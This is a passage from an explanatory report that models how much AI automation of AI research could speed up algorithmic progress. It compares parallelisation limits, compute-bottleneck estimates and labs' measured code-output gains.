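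They were surprised that 24 and 26 were so close, and settled on 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations use the same 2.5 for quality and only the one that gives 26 includes a penalty for lost diversity. If the other also included one, it would give about 12. The doubling is also generous. Under Greenblatt's assumption that algorithms supply two thirds of AI progress, algorithms have to improve 7 times as fast, not 10, to make overall progress five times as fast.

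### Can a lab keep finding uses for more researchers?

If the exponent is constant, doubling a lab's researchers always speeds up progress by the same percentage, however many it already has, so a lab with enough researchers could make any discovery in an afternoon. Trammell thinks this is implausible. He argues that there is a limit on how many researchers a lab can use at any given time, and that raising that limit is itself a research problem.

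He calls the means of raising it "parallelization technology". It includes tools, such as Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents, that divide up research, run the parts in parallel and combine the results. In his model, research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together. He thinks researchers have usually been scarcer, which is why growth models could ignore the technology. Automation could reverse this by making researchers abundant very quickly.

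Trammell considers three cases for a lab whose AI improves the algorithms that it runs on:

- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the limit doesn't matter.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier, progress still accelerates without end, but more gradually.
- If it only keeps pace with ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

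Trammell accepts much of the objection that AI systems should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything existing copies know, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. He expects that switching from human to machine researchers could bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers a lab can use. But he points out that there would still be a limit, which a fast-growing population of copies could reach.

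Another reply is that exponents estimated from human research may be too low for AI. Part of the loss attributed to crowding may be a fall in quality, because a growing field usually has to hire weaker researchers, whereas the ten-thousandth copy of a model is as good as the first. Copies also may not stay alike, and Trammell himself expects that labs will eventually be able to train teams of AIs to think more differently from one another than human colleagues do.

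A lab could also avoid much of the coordination problem by running fewer copies faster. This speeds up thinking and coding, but not the experiments themselves. A training run is partly a chain of calculations in which each step depends on the result of the one before. More chips let a lab run more chains at once, but finishing a chain sooner requires new technology, such as faster chips.

These replies make it likely that AI teams can grow much larger than human ones before extra members stop being useful, but they don't show how much larger. Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same amount of time to work on the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, to find out when extra agents start to duplicate work or get in each other's way.

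Until someone does this, it is risky to apply an exponent from small teams to 50,000 agents. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests why the exponent might fall as numbers grow: the researchers would do the most divisible tasks first, until almost nothing remained but waiting for experiments that have to run one after another. This could greatly reduce the speedup. Chan et al. (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that efficiency gains at their current pace would make a fully automated workforce 100 times larger. At a constant exponent of 0.4, this would increase speed 6.3-fold. If the lab's tools could coordinate only the first tenfold increase in the workforce, speed would increase 2.5-fold.

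### More copies or more capable ones?

Extra copies of a model can't do tasks that the model itself can't do. The standard growth model leaves this out because it adds all research labour into one quantity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, points out that in such a growth model, enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

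The paper replaces the single quantity with two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute produces on those tasks, so an increase in efficiency works like growth in the population of automated researchers. Compute here means only the inference compute that runs them. The tasks are complements, which means that plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. The paper's formula, with its baseline assumption about how well one task can substitute for another (an elasticity of 0.61), gives these values for research capacity, as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone:

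| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to the human staff | 10 times the staff | 100 times the staff | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 | 68 | 367 |

When AI can do half the tasks, increasing AI labour from 10 to 100 times the human staff adds little, because people still have to do the other half. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 90% adds nothing if AI labour only equals the human staff, because there aren't enough copies to make use of the wider range. Raising these figures to the power $\lambda$, which here covers duplication in the research effort as a whole, would convert them to progress multipliers.

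If a new model writes better code at the same cost, the paper counts the improvement as efficiency rather than capability, which is unusual. It assumes that doing a task very well is interchangeable with doing it adequately at a lower cost.

The paper also examines whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with a fixed number of chips and people. This requires each doubling of total research effort to more than double both efficiency and the limit that human-only tasks place on research. The central estimates are 1.07 doublings for efficiency and 3.45 for that limit. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80%. According to the paper, the data are too noisy for the 49% to be read as a probability. The analysis also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments, which could hold back research even if both conditions held.

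### Copies take chips from experiments

So far, running copies has not reduced the compute available for experiments. Now suppose the lab has to divide a fixed pool of chips between the two. Greenblatt's formula for Redwood Research uses a compute exponent of 0.45. With that exponent, giving a share $x$ of the pool to copies multiplies research output by $(1-x)^{0.45}$, before counting what the copies contribute.

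The lost experiments reduce output by about 2% if the copies take 5% of the pool, and by about 27% if they take half. For the range of compute exponents that Greenblatt finds plausible, 0.3 to 0.7, giving up half the pool reduces output by 19% to 38%.

Counting the experiments that copies displace would lower a multiplier of 25 calculated without them to about 24 if copies had displaced 5% of the experiments, and to about 18 if they had displaced half.

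The 5% in the definition of a superhuman AI researcher is also a share of the company's whole compute budget, most of which goes to uses other than AI researchers and their experiments. In Dean's projection for 2027, AI researchers use 5–10% of the company's compute and their experiments use 35%. The copies would then use 12–22% of the compute for these two purposes combined. If their share would otherwise have run experiments, running the copies on it would reduce output by about 6–11%.

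It can still be worth running many more copies. Suppose AI does all the research at a lab, with a parallelisation exponent of 0.4. Raising the copies' share of the compute pool from 5% to 50% gives the lab ten times as many copies, which alone would make progress 1.66 times as fast. The loss of experiments reduces this to 1.24 times. The best share is about a third, and beyond that each extra copy slows research. A higher parallelisation exponent would raise the best share, and a higher compute exponent would lower it.

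### When the price changes but the model doesn't

Labs regularly find ways to run an existing model with less compute. In July 2026 OpenAI described how it was getting more output from the same hardware with GPT-5.6. Its methods included better caching, which avoids repeating calculations, and speculative decoding, in which a faster process drafts tokens for the main model to check. GPT-5.6 made several of the improvements itself.

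Suppose an improvement like this halves the cost per token at the fully automated lab. The lab gives 5% of its research chips to copies and has a multiplier of 25. It could use the saving in several ways:

| Use of the saving | New multiplier |
|---|---|
| Run twice as many copies | 29 |
| Run the same number of copies twice as fast | 37 |
| Run the same copies as before and give the spare chips to experiments | 25.3 |

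In the last row, the baseline without AI keeps its original supply of experiment compute. The middle option may not be available, because cheaper tokens aren't always generated faster. If heavy customer demand forced the lab to run its copies at half speed, the multiplier would drop from 25 to 17.

The benefit of a lower price also depends on how much of the research the model can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats halving the cost of AI labour as equivalent to doubling its supply. For a lab that starts with ten times as much AI labour as human labour, halving the cost raises research capacity by 11% if AI can do half the tasks, and by 83% if it can do nine tenths.

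## How does the multiplier change with the compute available for experiments?

A lab with more chips for experiments improves its algorithms faster, but it doesn't necessarily have a higher progress multiplier. Under a Cobb-Douglas production function, extra compute speeds up research with AI and research without it by the same factor, so the ratio of the two speeds, which is the multiplier, stays the same. Suppose two labs have equal staff and use the same model, which raises effective labour tenfold, but one lab has 16 times as much experiment compute. With exponents of 0.5 on labour and compute, the lab with more compute progresses four times as fast as the other, and both have a multiplier of about 3.2.

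Compute changes the multiplier only if AI use alters the compute budget, for example because running copies of the model uses chips that would otherwise run experiments, or if labour substitutes for compute more or less easily than Cobb-Douglas assumes. Most of the debate is about whether substitution is harder than Cobb-Douglas assumes, and by how much.

### Three labs with the same model

Under a CES function with $\rho = -0.5$ and equal weights, the same AI model has different multipliers at labs with different amounts of compute. The three labs below have equal staff, and AI multiplies the effective labour of each by ten. The middle lab's pace without AI is set to 1.

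| Experiment compute | Pace without AI | Pace with AI | Multiplier | Multiplier with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 3.4 | 9 |

The smallest lab was already short of chips, so extra help with research speeds it up little. The largest had more chips than its staff could use well, and AI lets it use them well. Under Cobb-Douglas with equal exponents, all three labs would have a multiplier of about 3.2 and no ceiling.

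The same results follow from a formula that needs no chip counts. Let $s$ be the elasticity of progress to experiment compute before AI arrives, and $k$ the factor by which AI raises effective labour. Then

$$M = \left[(1-s)\,k^{\rho} + s\right]^{1/\rho}$$

In the three labs, $s$ is two thirds, one half and one third. When $\rho$ is negative and $k$ grows without limit, the multiplier approaches a ceiling of $s^{1/\rho}$.

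Changing $s$ can move the ceiling as much as changing $\rho$. At $\rho = -0.2$, the ceiling is 32 if $s$ is one half. Greenblatt's compute exponent of 0.45 would raise it to 54. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses a compute elasticity of about two thirds, which would lower the ceiling from 32 to 7.6.

### Is there a ceiling at all?

Epoch AI has used CES to argue that a shortage of compute would soon stop AI from accelerating its own development. It cited as an example a study of US manufacturing that found an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of about 0.7, or a $\rho$ of about −0.4. If AI research worked the same way and $s$ were one half, progress on a fixed stock of chips could never be more than about six times faster.

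Tom Davidson answers this argument in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He had heard that economy-wide estimates of $\rho$ ranged from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100. He thinks $\rho$ is most likely between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, so he expects any ceiling to be about 30 or higher.

Davidson gives several reasons why factories may be a poor guide to AI research. In the economic studies, the ratio of labour to capital often varies by a factor of about two, whereas automation could raise research labour a thousandfold. The studies measure the effect of adding workers to a business, but AI would also make the workers faster and cleverer.

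Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to Cobb-Douglas. Davidson's explanation, borrowed from the economist Chad Jones, is that a business that suddenly gains workers can't use them well at first, but in time finds methods that suit its new mix of labour and equipment. AI researchers who think quickly might find such methods in days or weeks. If so, a lab's multiplier would rise after it deployed a model, even if the model and chips stayed the same.

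His main point is that there are many ways to improve AI. CES describes a process that stalls when one input runs short, but a lab needs only one method that works. It could learn from small experiments, design better ones, write software that gets more out of existing models, or have models generate their own training data. It would choose whichever made the best use of plentiful labour. In principle, enough AI workers could even do a training run's arithmetic themselves.

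Another of his reasons is that the usual estimates imply ceilings he finds too low. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, he considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Because he infers $\rho$ from a guess about the ceiling, that $\rho$ is not independent evidence about the ceiling. The inferred $\rho$ also depends on $s$, since a ceiling of 30 implies a $\rho$ of −0.2 if $s$ is one half, but about −0.12 if $s$ is two thirds.

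Davidson adds that values of $\rho$ between −0.2 and 0 make little difference until AI has increased research labour by several orders of magnitude. But the difference in the multiplier appears sooner. When $s$ is one half, ten times the labour gives a multiplier of 2.8 at $\rho = -0.2$ and 3.2 under Cobb-Douglas, while a thousand times the labour gives 10 and 32.

Greenblatt argues against a strongly negative $\rho$ in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025). He points out that the compute used in AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. He thinks research labour grew only 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If compute and labour were hard to substitute for each other, one of them should have become almost worthless over that period.

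Suppose $\rho$ is −0.5 and compute and labour are in balance now. Then in 2012, with ten million times less compute and a thousand times less labour, doubling the number of researchers would have made progress only 0.6% faster, which is a strangely small effect. CES with a negative $\rho$ also predicts that labs will spend a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips get cheaper, and Greenblatt sees no sign of that.

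Greenblatt had made the same argument in a comment on Davidson's essay. Davidson agreed it was a good argument against a simple CES function of labour and compute, but thought it was weaker if large experiments are the scarce input.

### Raw compute or near-frontier experiments?

A near-frontier experiment is one close in size to the lab's largest training runs. Some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and others show their value only in large ones. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a researcher from a leading AI company gives the examples of generative adversarial networks, which pit two neural networks against each other, and training on human ratings of a model's answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

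If a lab doubles its research compute but quadruples its largest training run, it can run only half as many near-frontier experiments as before. Better algorithms don't raise that number, because they improve the large training run and the experiments in the same proportion.

A lab's multiplier can therefore fall as its frontier models grow. Suppose we count near-frontier experiments instead of compute in the three-lab example, and the middle lab makes its training runs four times larger without adding research compute. It can then run only a quarter as many of these experiments, so its multiplier falls to that of the smallest lab. The same model now makes its research 1.7 times faster instead of 2.3 times, and the ceiling drops from 4 to 2.25.

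*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tests both views on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu assume that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. When chips become cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy many more chips per person. A company that can't will hardly change its mix. They estimate

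$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r}$$

where $K$ is research compute, $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ is the wage, $r$ is the price of compute and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to staff, compute per person rises by $\sigma$%.

The estimate of 2.58 for raw compute comes from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Chips became far cheaper relative to wages, and compute per person rose more than proportionally. Whitfill and Wu got the −0.10 for near-frontier experiments by adding the size of each company's training runs to the equation, which allows for larger models needing larger experiments. The growth in training runs then accounted for most of the rise in compute per person. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, so this estimate amounts to zero.

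The two results disagree even about whether a richer lab should have a higher multiplier. For the three labs, with equal weights and a tenfold increase in labour, the multipliers would be:

| Elasticity of substitution | Lab with 0.25 | Lab with 1 | Lab with 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (estimate for raw compute) | 6.6 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.67 ($\rho = -0.5$) | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
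| 0 (roughly the estimate for near-frontier experiments) | 1 | 1 | 4 |

In the last row, lab size means the number of near-frontier experiments. If labour and compute can easily replace each other, the lab with the fewest chips gains the most from AI, because new labour can do the work of the chips it lacks. If labour and compute can't replace each other at all, only a lab with idle chips gains anything.

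Both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the Cobb-Douglas value of 1 and in the range where compute is a bottleneck. They also treat all labour as alike, so we can't tell from their data whether faster or more capable researchers would replace compute more easily than extra staff do.

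Still, a correct equation based on raw compute shouldn't give such a different answer once it includes the size of training runs. This suggests the simpler version leaves something out, although the longer one may be wrong too. Historical data may never distinguish between the two explanations, because cheaper chips and bigger models arrived at the same time. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets, which would measure the effect of compute directly.

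Davidson has two replies to the near-frontier argument. First, labs might learn to predict large-scale results from smaller and smaller experiments. Second, he thinks the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the previous decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. However, growth in research staff might have made up for some of the loss, and nobody has counted the experiments.

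In the comments on his essay, Greenblatt suggests that automated researchers could aim for smaller models. He estimates that using a thousandth of the training compute would set a lab back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which a fast enough lab could make up. But this works only if the smaller models are big enough to show which ideas are good.

### How labour can save compute

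Kokotajlo and Lifland's superhuman coder forecast gives more detail on what labour can do when chips are scarce. In their forecast, coding 100 times faster makes progress 5 times faster, which would correspond to an exponent of 0.35 on coding labour in a Cobb-Douglas function.

The largest gain comes from moving chips between teams. If a lab's best team has 20% of the chips, giving it all of them would make it perhaps 1.5 times faster rather than 5 times, because the chips would be mostly idle while people wrote the code for the next experiment. The other teams would lose more than the best team gained. Once coding takes almost no time, the team can start each experiment soon after the last one ends, and having all the chips could make it about five times faster.

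Labour can also save compute directly. AI coders can find bugs before an experiment starts, redesign projects to need smaller runs, and catch failures overnight. Even medium-sized experiments at leading companies often run unattended at night. The midpoints of Kokotajlo and Lifland's ranges for smaller experiments and less waste imply that the same chips would do the work of about 2.4 times as many.

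A lab gains less this way if it already used its chips well. One researcher Forethought interviewed thought labs already used their chips very efficiently, especially in large experiments. If a lab already gave all its chips to its most urgent project and could gain nothing by moving them, the calculated speed-up would fall from 5.8 to about 2.8.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier of 25 draws on an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, which also gives a rough idea of how much compute matters. By their median answers, a tenth of the compute would slow them to 60% of their current speed, and ten times the compute would make them 1.18 times as fast. These answers imply a compute exponent of about 0.22 for the cut and 0.07 for the increase. The elasticity falls as compute becomes more plentiful, as CES with a negative $\rho$ predicts, but six people are far too few to establish this pattern.

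Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the poll's 60% to 40% to fit leading labs, which raises the exponent for the cut to 0.4. They chose the 40% by judgement rather than measurement.

### Adding research judgement

The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 replaces such lists of separate gains with a production function in two stages. Coding labour and compute together determine how many experiments a lab can carry out, and research judgement determines how much it learns from each:

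$$X = \left[\alpha C^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad R = T \times X$$

$R$ is research effort, which drives algorithmic progress, $X$ is the rate of experiments, and $T$ is the average quality of research judgement. $L$ is total coding labour raised to the power 0.5, because extra coders get in each other's way, and $C$ is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, because extra chips also bring diminishing returns. The default $\rho$ is about −0.155, which is within the range Davidson prefers.

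Coding labour comes from people and AI together, across many kinds of coding task. A task that AI can't do holds back the others, so automating most coding helps much less than automating all of it. AI affects judgement separately, by taking over the choice of experiments from the people whose judgement it surpasses. At any moment, the multiplier is

$$M = \frac{T_{\text{AI}}}{T_0} \times \frac{X_{\text{AI}}}{X_0}$$

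If AI made experiments three times as frequent and judgement 1.5 times as good, the multiplier would be 4.5.

The project estimates that ten times the experiment compute would raise research effort about 2.5-fold, while a hundred times the human coders would only double it. Even unlimited coding labour would have a ceiling of about 15-fold. With the default settings, that ceiling would be about 11-fold at a lab with a quarter of the compute and 21-fold with four times the compute. The project is very unsure of the ceiling, with a 90% interval of 2 to 201.

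Better judgement can take a lab past the ceiling. In a simple CES function of labour and compute, cleverer researchers count as more labour, and the multiplier levels off however clever they become. But in the AI Futures model, judgement multiplies the value of every experiment, so doubling the quality of judgement would raise a ceiling of 15 on the multiplier from coding to 30. The model also limits how good judgement can get, but that limit doesn't depend on the number of chips.

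So two forecasters could agree on how severe the compute bottleneck is and still disagree about the multiplier, because they treat judgement differently. No data yet shows which treatment is right, and many of the model's settings are guesses. The model also leaves out the possibility that a lab could raise the multiplier by moving to research that needs less compute.

### What researchers at AI companies expected

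In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine 30 copies of every employee, each working 30 times as fast. That is a 900-fold increase in labour. The copies had the same abilities as the employees and ran on compute of their own, while compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate. Each researcher estimated how long it would take to make several years' worth of ordinary progress in AI capabilities:

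| Researcher | Years of ordinary progress, and years needed with the copies | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in 2; 10 in 4–5; 30 in 10 | 1.5; 2–2.5; 3 |
| 2 | 5 in 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 in 0.3; 10 in 3–4 | 10; 2.5–3.3 |
| 5 | 3 in 1; 10 in 1–2 | 3; 5–10 |

Most of them said the main obstacle was the time experiments take to run. One already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so he or she didn't expect an enormous speed-up from more labour. Others saw more room for improvement. One thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, and that the copies might be better at picking those. Another pointed out that fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to particular tasks, needs little compute and is short of skilled people, so the copies could do much more of it.

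The answers concern overall AI progress, so they need converting to be comparable with a progress multiplier. If algorithms supply two thirds of AI progress, overall speed-ups of 1.5, 5 and 20 correspond to multipliers of about 1.75, 7 and 29.5. With a parallelisation exponent of 0.4, the 900-fold increase in labour is equivalent to making everyone about 117 times faster. The elasticity of algorithmic progress to serial labour would then be about 0.12 for the most pessimistic answer, 0.41 for the typical answer of 5 and 0.71 for the most optimistic. Greenblatt's plausible range of 0.3 to 0.7 covers most of the span between these values, but not the low end.

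The expected speed-up also depends on the time horizon. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to come ten times as fast, but ten years' worth to come only about three times as fast. Researchers 1 and 5 expected larger speed-ups over longer periods. These estimates are averages over several years, so they only approximate a progress multiplier, which measures the pace at a single moment.

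Forethought found the five through its own contacts and considers them most representative of people who expect fast progress. Their detailed answers also don't match their overall ones. They separately estimated the gains from avoiding bugs, designing better experiments, running smaller ones and sharing resources better. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied those gains together and got a typical speed-up of 14, almost three times the overall answer of 5. Some of the gains probably overlap, because compute saved by stopping a buggy experiment early can't be saved again by making the experiment smaller. This is a reason to distrust lists of separate gains, including the one behind the superhuman coder's multiplier.

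Other estimates for full automation are similarly wide. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* holds experiment compute constant and estimates that progress would initially be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

### SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp

It is hard to imagine what a lab could do with far more labour than any lab has ever had. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt approaches the question from the other direction and asks how much a lab would lose if it had far less. He describes three companies that use the same total amount of compute:

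| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading company that hired quickly | Among the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

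AutomatedCorp stands for a lab whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. They do 50 years of work in one calendar year, so for each year of work, the lab's 10 million chips give them as much computation as 200,000 chips would give human researchers. SlowCorp is NormalCorp as it would be if people thought 50 times more slowly.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. He argues that if losing that much labour slows research at least tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp's speed-up would be about 20 times. Anyone who expects a much smaller speed-up has to explain why human researchers happen to be at the point where extra speed stops helping.

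He tries to make the two steps comparable. NormalCorp has 5 times SlowCorp's staff, but AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's, because extra people add less as an organisation grows. He allows for this with a parallelisation exponent of 0.7 between SlowCorp and NormalCorp and 0.3 between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp. Leaving quality aside, each step then raises effective serial labour by a factor of about 160.

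But equal changes in labour have equal effects only under Cobb-Douglas. If NormalCorp starts with labour and compute in balance, CES gives these results:

| $\rho$ | SlowCorp's slowdown | AutomatedCorp's speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 13 | 13 |
| −0.2 | 23 | 7 |
| −0.5 | 47 | 3.4 |

If $\rho$ is negative, someone can believe without contradiction that SlowCorp would be hopeless and that AutomatedCorp would be only a few times faster than NormalCorp. The comparison is therefore good evidence against a low multiplier only if we have another reason to think $\rho$ is close to zero.

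Greenblatt anticipates this objection. He imagines aliens who have our chips but think 50 times more slowly, with researchers only as good as our median ones. They could use the same reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that working at human speed would hardly help them. Davidson replies that such aliens would have more chips than they could use, whereas real labs compete for both chips and researchers, which suggests that both are valuable to them now, as the balanced case assumes. Labs choose how much to spend on each, so a rough balance wouldn't be a coincidence. Greenblatt answers that no lab can buy researchers who think 50 times as fast, so the balance in its budget shows little about what such researchers would be worth.

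Another objection is that unsuitable methods, as well as a lack of labour, would slow SlowCorp down. It would have 625,000 chips per researcher, and a normal large training run takes longer than the week it has. Labs designed their methods for people working at human speed. A company that had always had many chips and little labour would have automated more of its experiments and learned to train models in a day. It would probably still be slower than NormalCorp, but how much slower is hard to guess. AutomatedCorp would also start with unsuitable methods, but it would have 50 years of working time to replace them.

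Greenblatt doubts that studying how research works today can settle the question, but thinks that experiments that vary the amount of labour might. A lab could run a small version now by giving some teams far more AI help than others while keeping their compute equal. Repeating this with different amounts of compute would show whether the gain from AI depends on how much compute a team has.

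## Why can two labs get different multipliers from the same model?

Two labs with the same model and the same chips for running it and for experiments can still have different multipliers, because they may integrate the model differently. Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition allows for this because it assumes that each project uses AI as it normally would. One lab might connect the model to all its internal code and data and let it start experiments, while another lets staff use it only through a chat window. Labs also differ in how much AI-written work people have to check, how well their staff know the tools, and what they do with the time they save.

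Kwa's note for METR, which estimates researcher uplift from Anthropic's code output, shows how much some of these differences can matter.

### From code to research

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged as of May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

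Kwa's researcher uplift of about 2.8 is the square root of this eightfold rise, because coding takes up half the working week in that example. In general, the Cobb-Douglas uplift is $U = M^{\beta}$, where $M$ is the rise in code output and $\beta$ is the share of working time spent on code before AI. The formula assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If AI also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be 3.2, so a lab that also uses the model for analysis and writing gets a larger uplift.

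The half is a rough guess. It is about the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable, and Kwa says a more thorough analysis should vary it. Doing so changes the result a lot. The last column uses Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55 to convert researcher uplift into a progress multiplier:

| Share of time spent on code before AI | Researcher uplift | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
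| 30% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 2.2 |

So two labs could report the same eightfold rise in code and have quite different multipliers. A lab whose staff mostly build training software would be near the bottom of the table, and one whose staff mostly plan experiments and discuss the results would be near the top.

### Why the answer hardly depends on substitutability

Kwa also tries a CES function, in which $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work and $g$ is how many times faster an hour of coding goes:

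$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

Outsiders can't observe $g$, but they know that $M$ is 8, and for any $\sigma$ the two equations then give both $g$ and $U$. With half the time originally spent on code, the results are:

| $\sigma$ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent on code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
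| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

In the first row, code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers move most of their coding time to other work. For code output to still rise eightfold, each hour of coding must have become 23 times as productive. In the last row, code can stand in for much of the other work, so researchers spend most of the week on it and a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough. The larger speed-up in the first row is worth only about as much as the smaller one in the last row because the extra code is less useful.

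These uplifts are nearly equal only because $M$ happens to be 8. For small changes in $\sigma$ around 1, the effect on uplift is proportional to $-\ln M + (\ln M)^2/2$, which is zero when $M$ is $e^2$, or about 7.4. If a lab's code output had risen thirtyfold, the same three values of $\sigma$ would give uplifts of 3.5, 5.5 and 8.5. Even when $M$ is 8, the uplift depends on the share of time spent on code. Over the same range of $\sigma$, it is 1.8 to 1.9 with a 30% share and 4.3 to 4.5 with a 70% share.

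### Moving time to the work AI can't do

These results assume that researchers divide their time in whatever way helps research most. Kwa calls this assumption "somewhat dubious", because convenience, enjoyment and company policy also affect how they spend it.

Suppose two labs both have a $\sigma$ of 0.5, about the lowest value Kwa finds plausible, and the model makes an hour of coding 23 times as productive at both. Staff at the first lab cut coding from half their time to 17% and spend the rest on planning, analysis and discussion. Their code output rises 8-fold and their uplift is 2.75. Staff at the second lab enjoy working with coding agents and still spend half their time on coding. Their code output rises 23-fold, but their uplift is only 1.9. Someone who applied the square-root rule to the second lab's code output would estimate an uplift of 4.8 and wrongly conclude that it was the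 faster lab.

### Longer code and less useful code

A lab can also produce more lines of code without producing more useful code, because AI often uses more lines than a person to do the same thing. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines (a 95% interval) on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code for the same work were now 1.83 times as long (Kwa's central figure), the eightfold increase would shrink to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2.1.

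AI may also speed up routine code more than critical code. Kwa models this separately and gets an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7, or 1.8 to 2.1 after adjusting for longer code. Some of the extra code is barely useful, as when METR staff redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

Kwa still thinks 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, and rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The newer models aren't noticeably wordier, so longer code can't explain most of that rise. This argument addresses the worry about length better than the worry about usefulness, since people may write more marginal code as it takes less effort.

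Nate Rush, also at METR, takes both worries more seriously. Rush suggests that code might be 1.5 times as long and about half of it nearly worthless, which would leave around 2.5 times as much real code as before. The square-root rule then gives an uplift of about 1.6.

Labs' rules affect the count too. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, and a lab that did would probably get more lines. Anthropic also averages over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so the result could change if salespeople started coding.

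Epoch AI used a different measure for 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, whose code is public. It had three AI models estimate how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which someone contributed contained more than an estimated 24 hours of work, up from 2% a year earlier. This doesn't show whether OpenAI's engineers gained more or less than Anthropic's, because nobody has applied either measure to both companies.

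### The software around the model

To work on a codebase, a model needs a harness, the software that gives it instructions and tools and controls what stays in its memory. Labs can build their own, and a better one can make a large difference when memory and time are tightly limited. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) changed how a harness shortened old material and responded when the model got stuck. The same model then solved 72 of 169 coding tasks, up from 43. But it could keep only about 20,000 tokens in view and had eight minutes per task, much tighter limits than a frontier lab would set.

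With stronger models and ordinary limits, most differences between harnesses are small. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists coding scores between 23% and 39% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, depending on the harness. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range is 73% to 78%. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex probably did no better than METR's own simpler harnesses on long software tasks.

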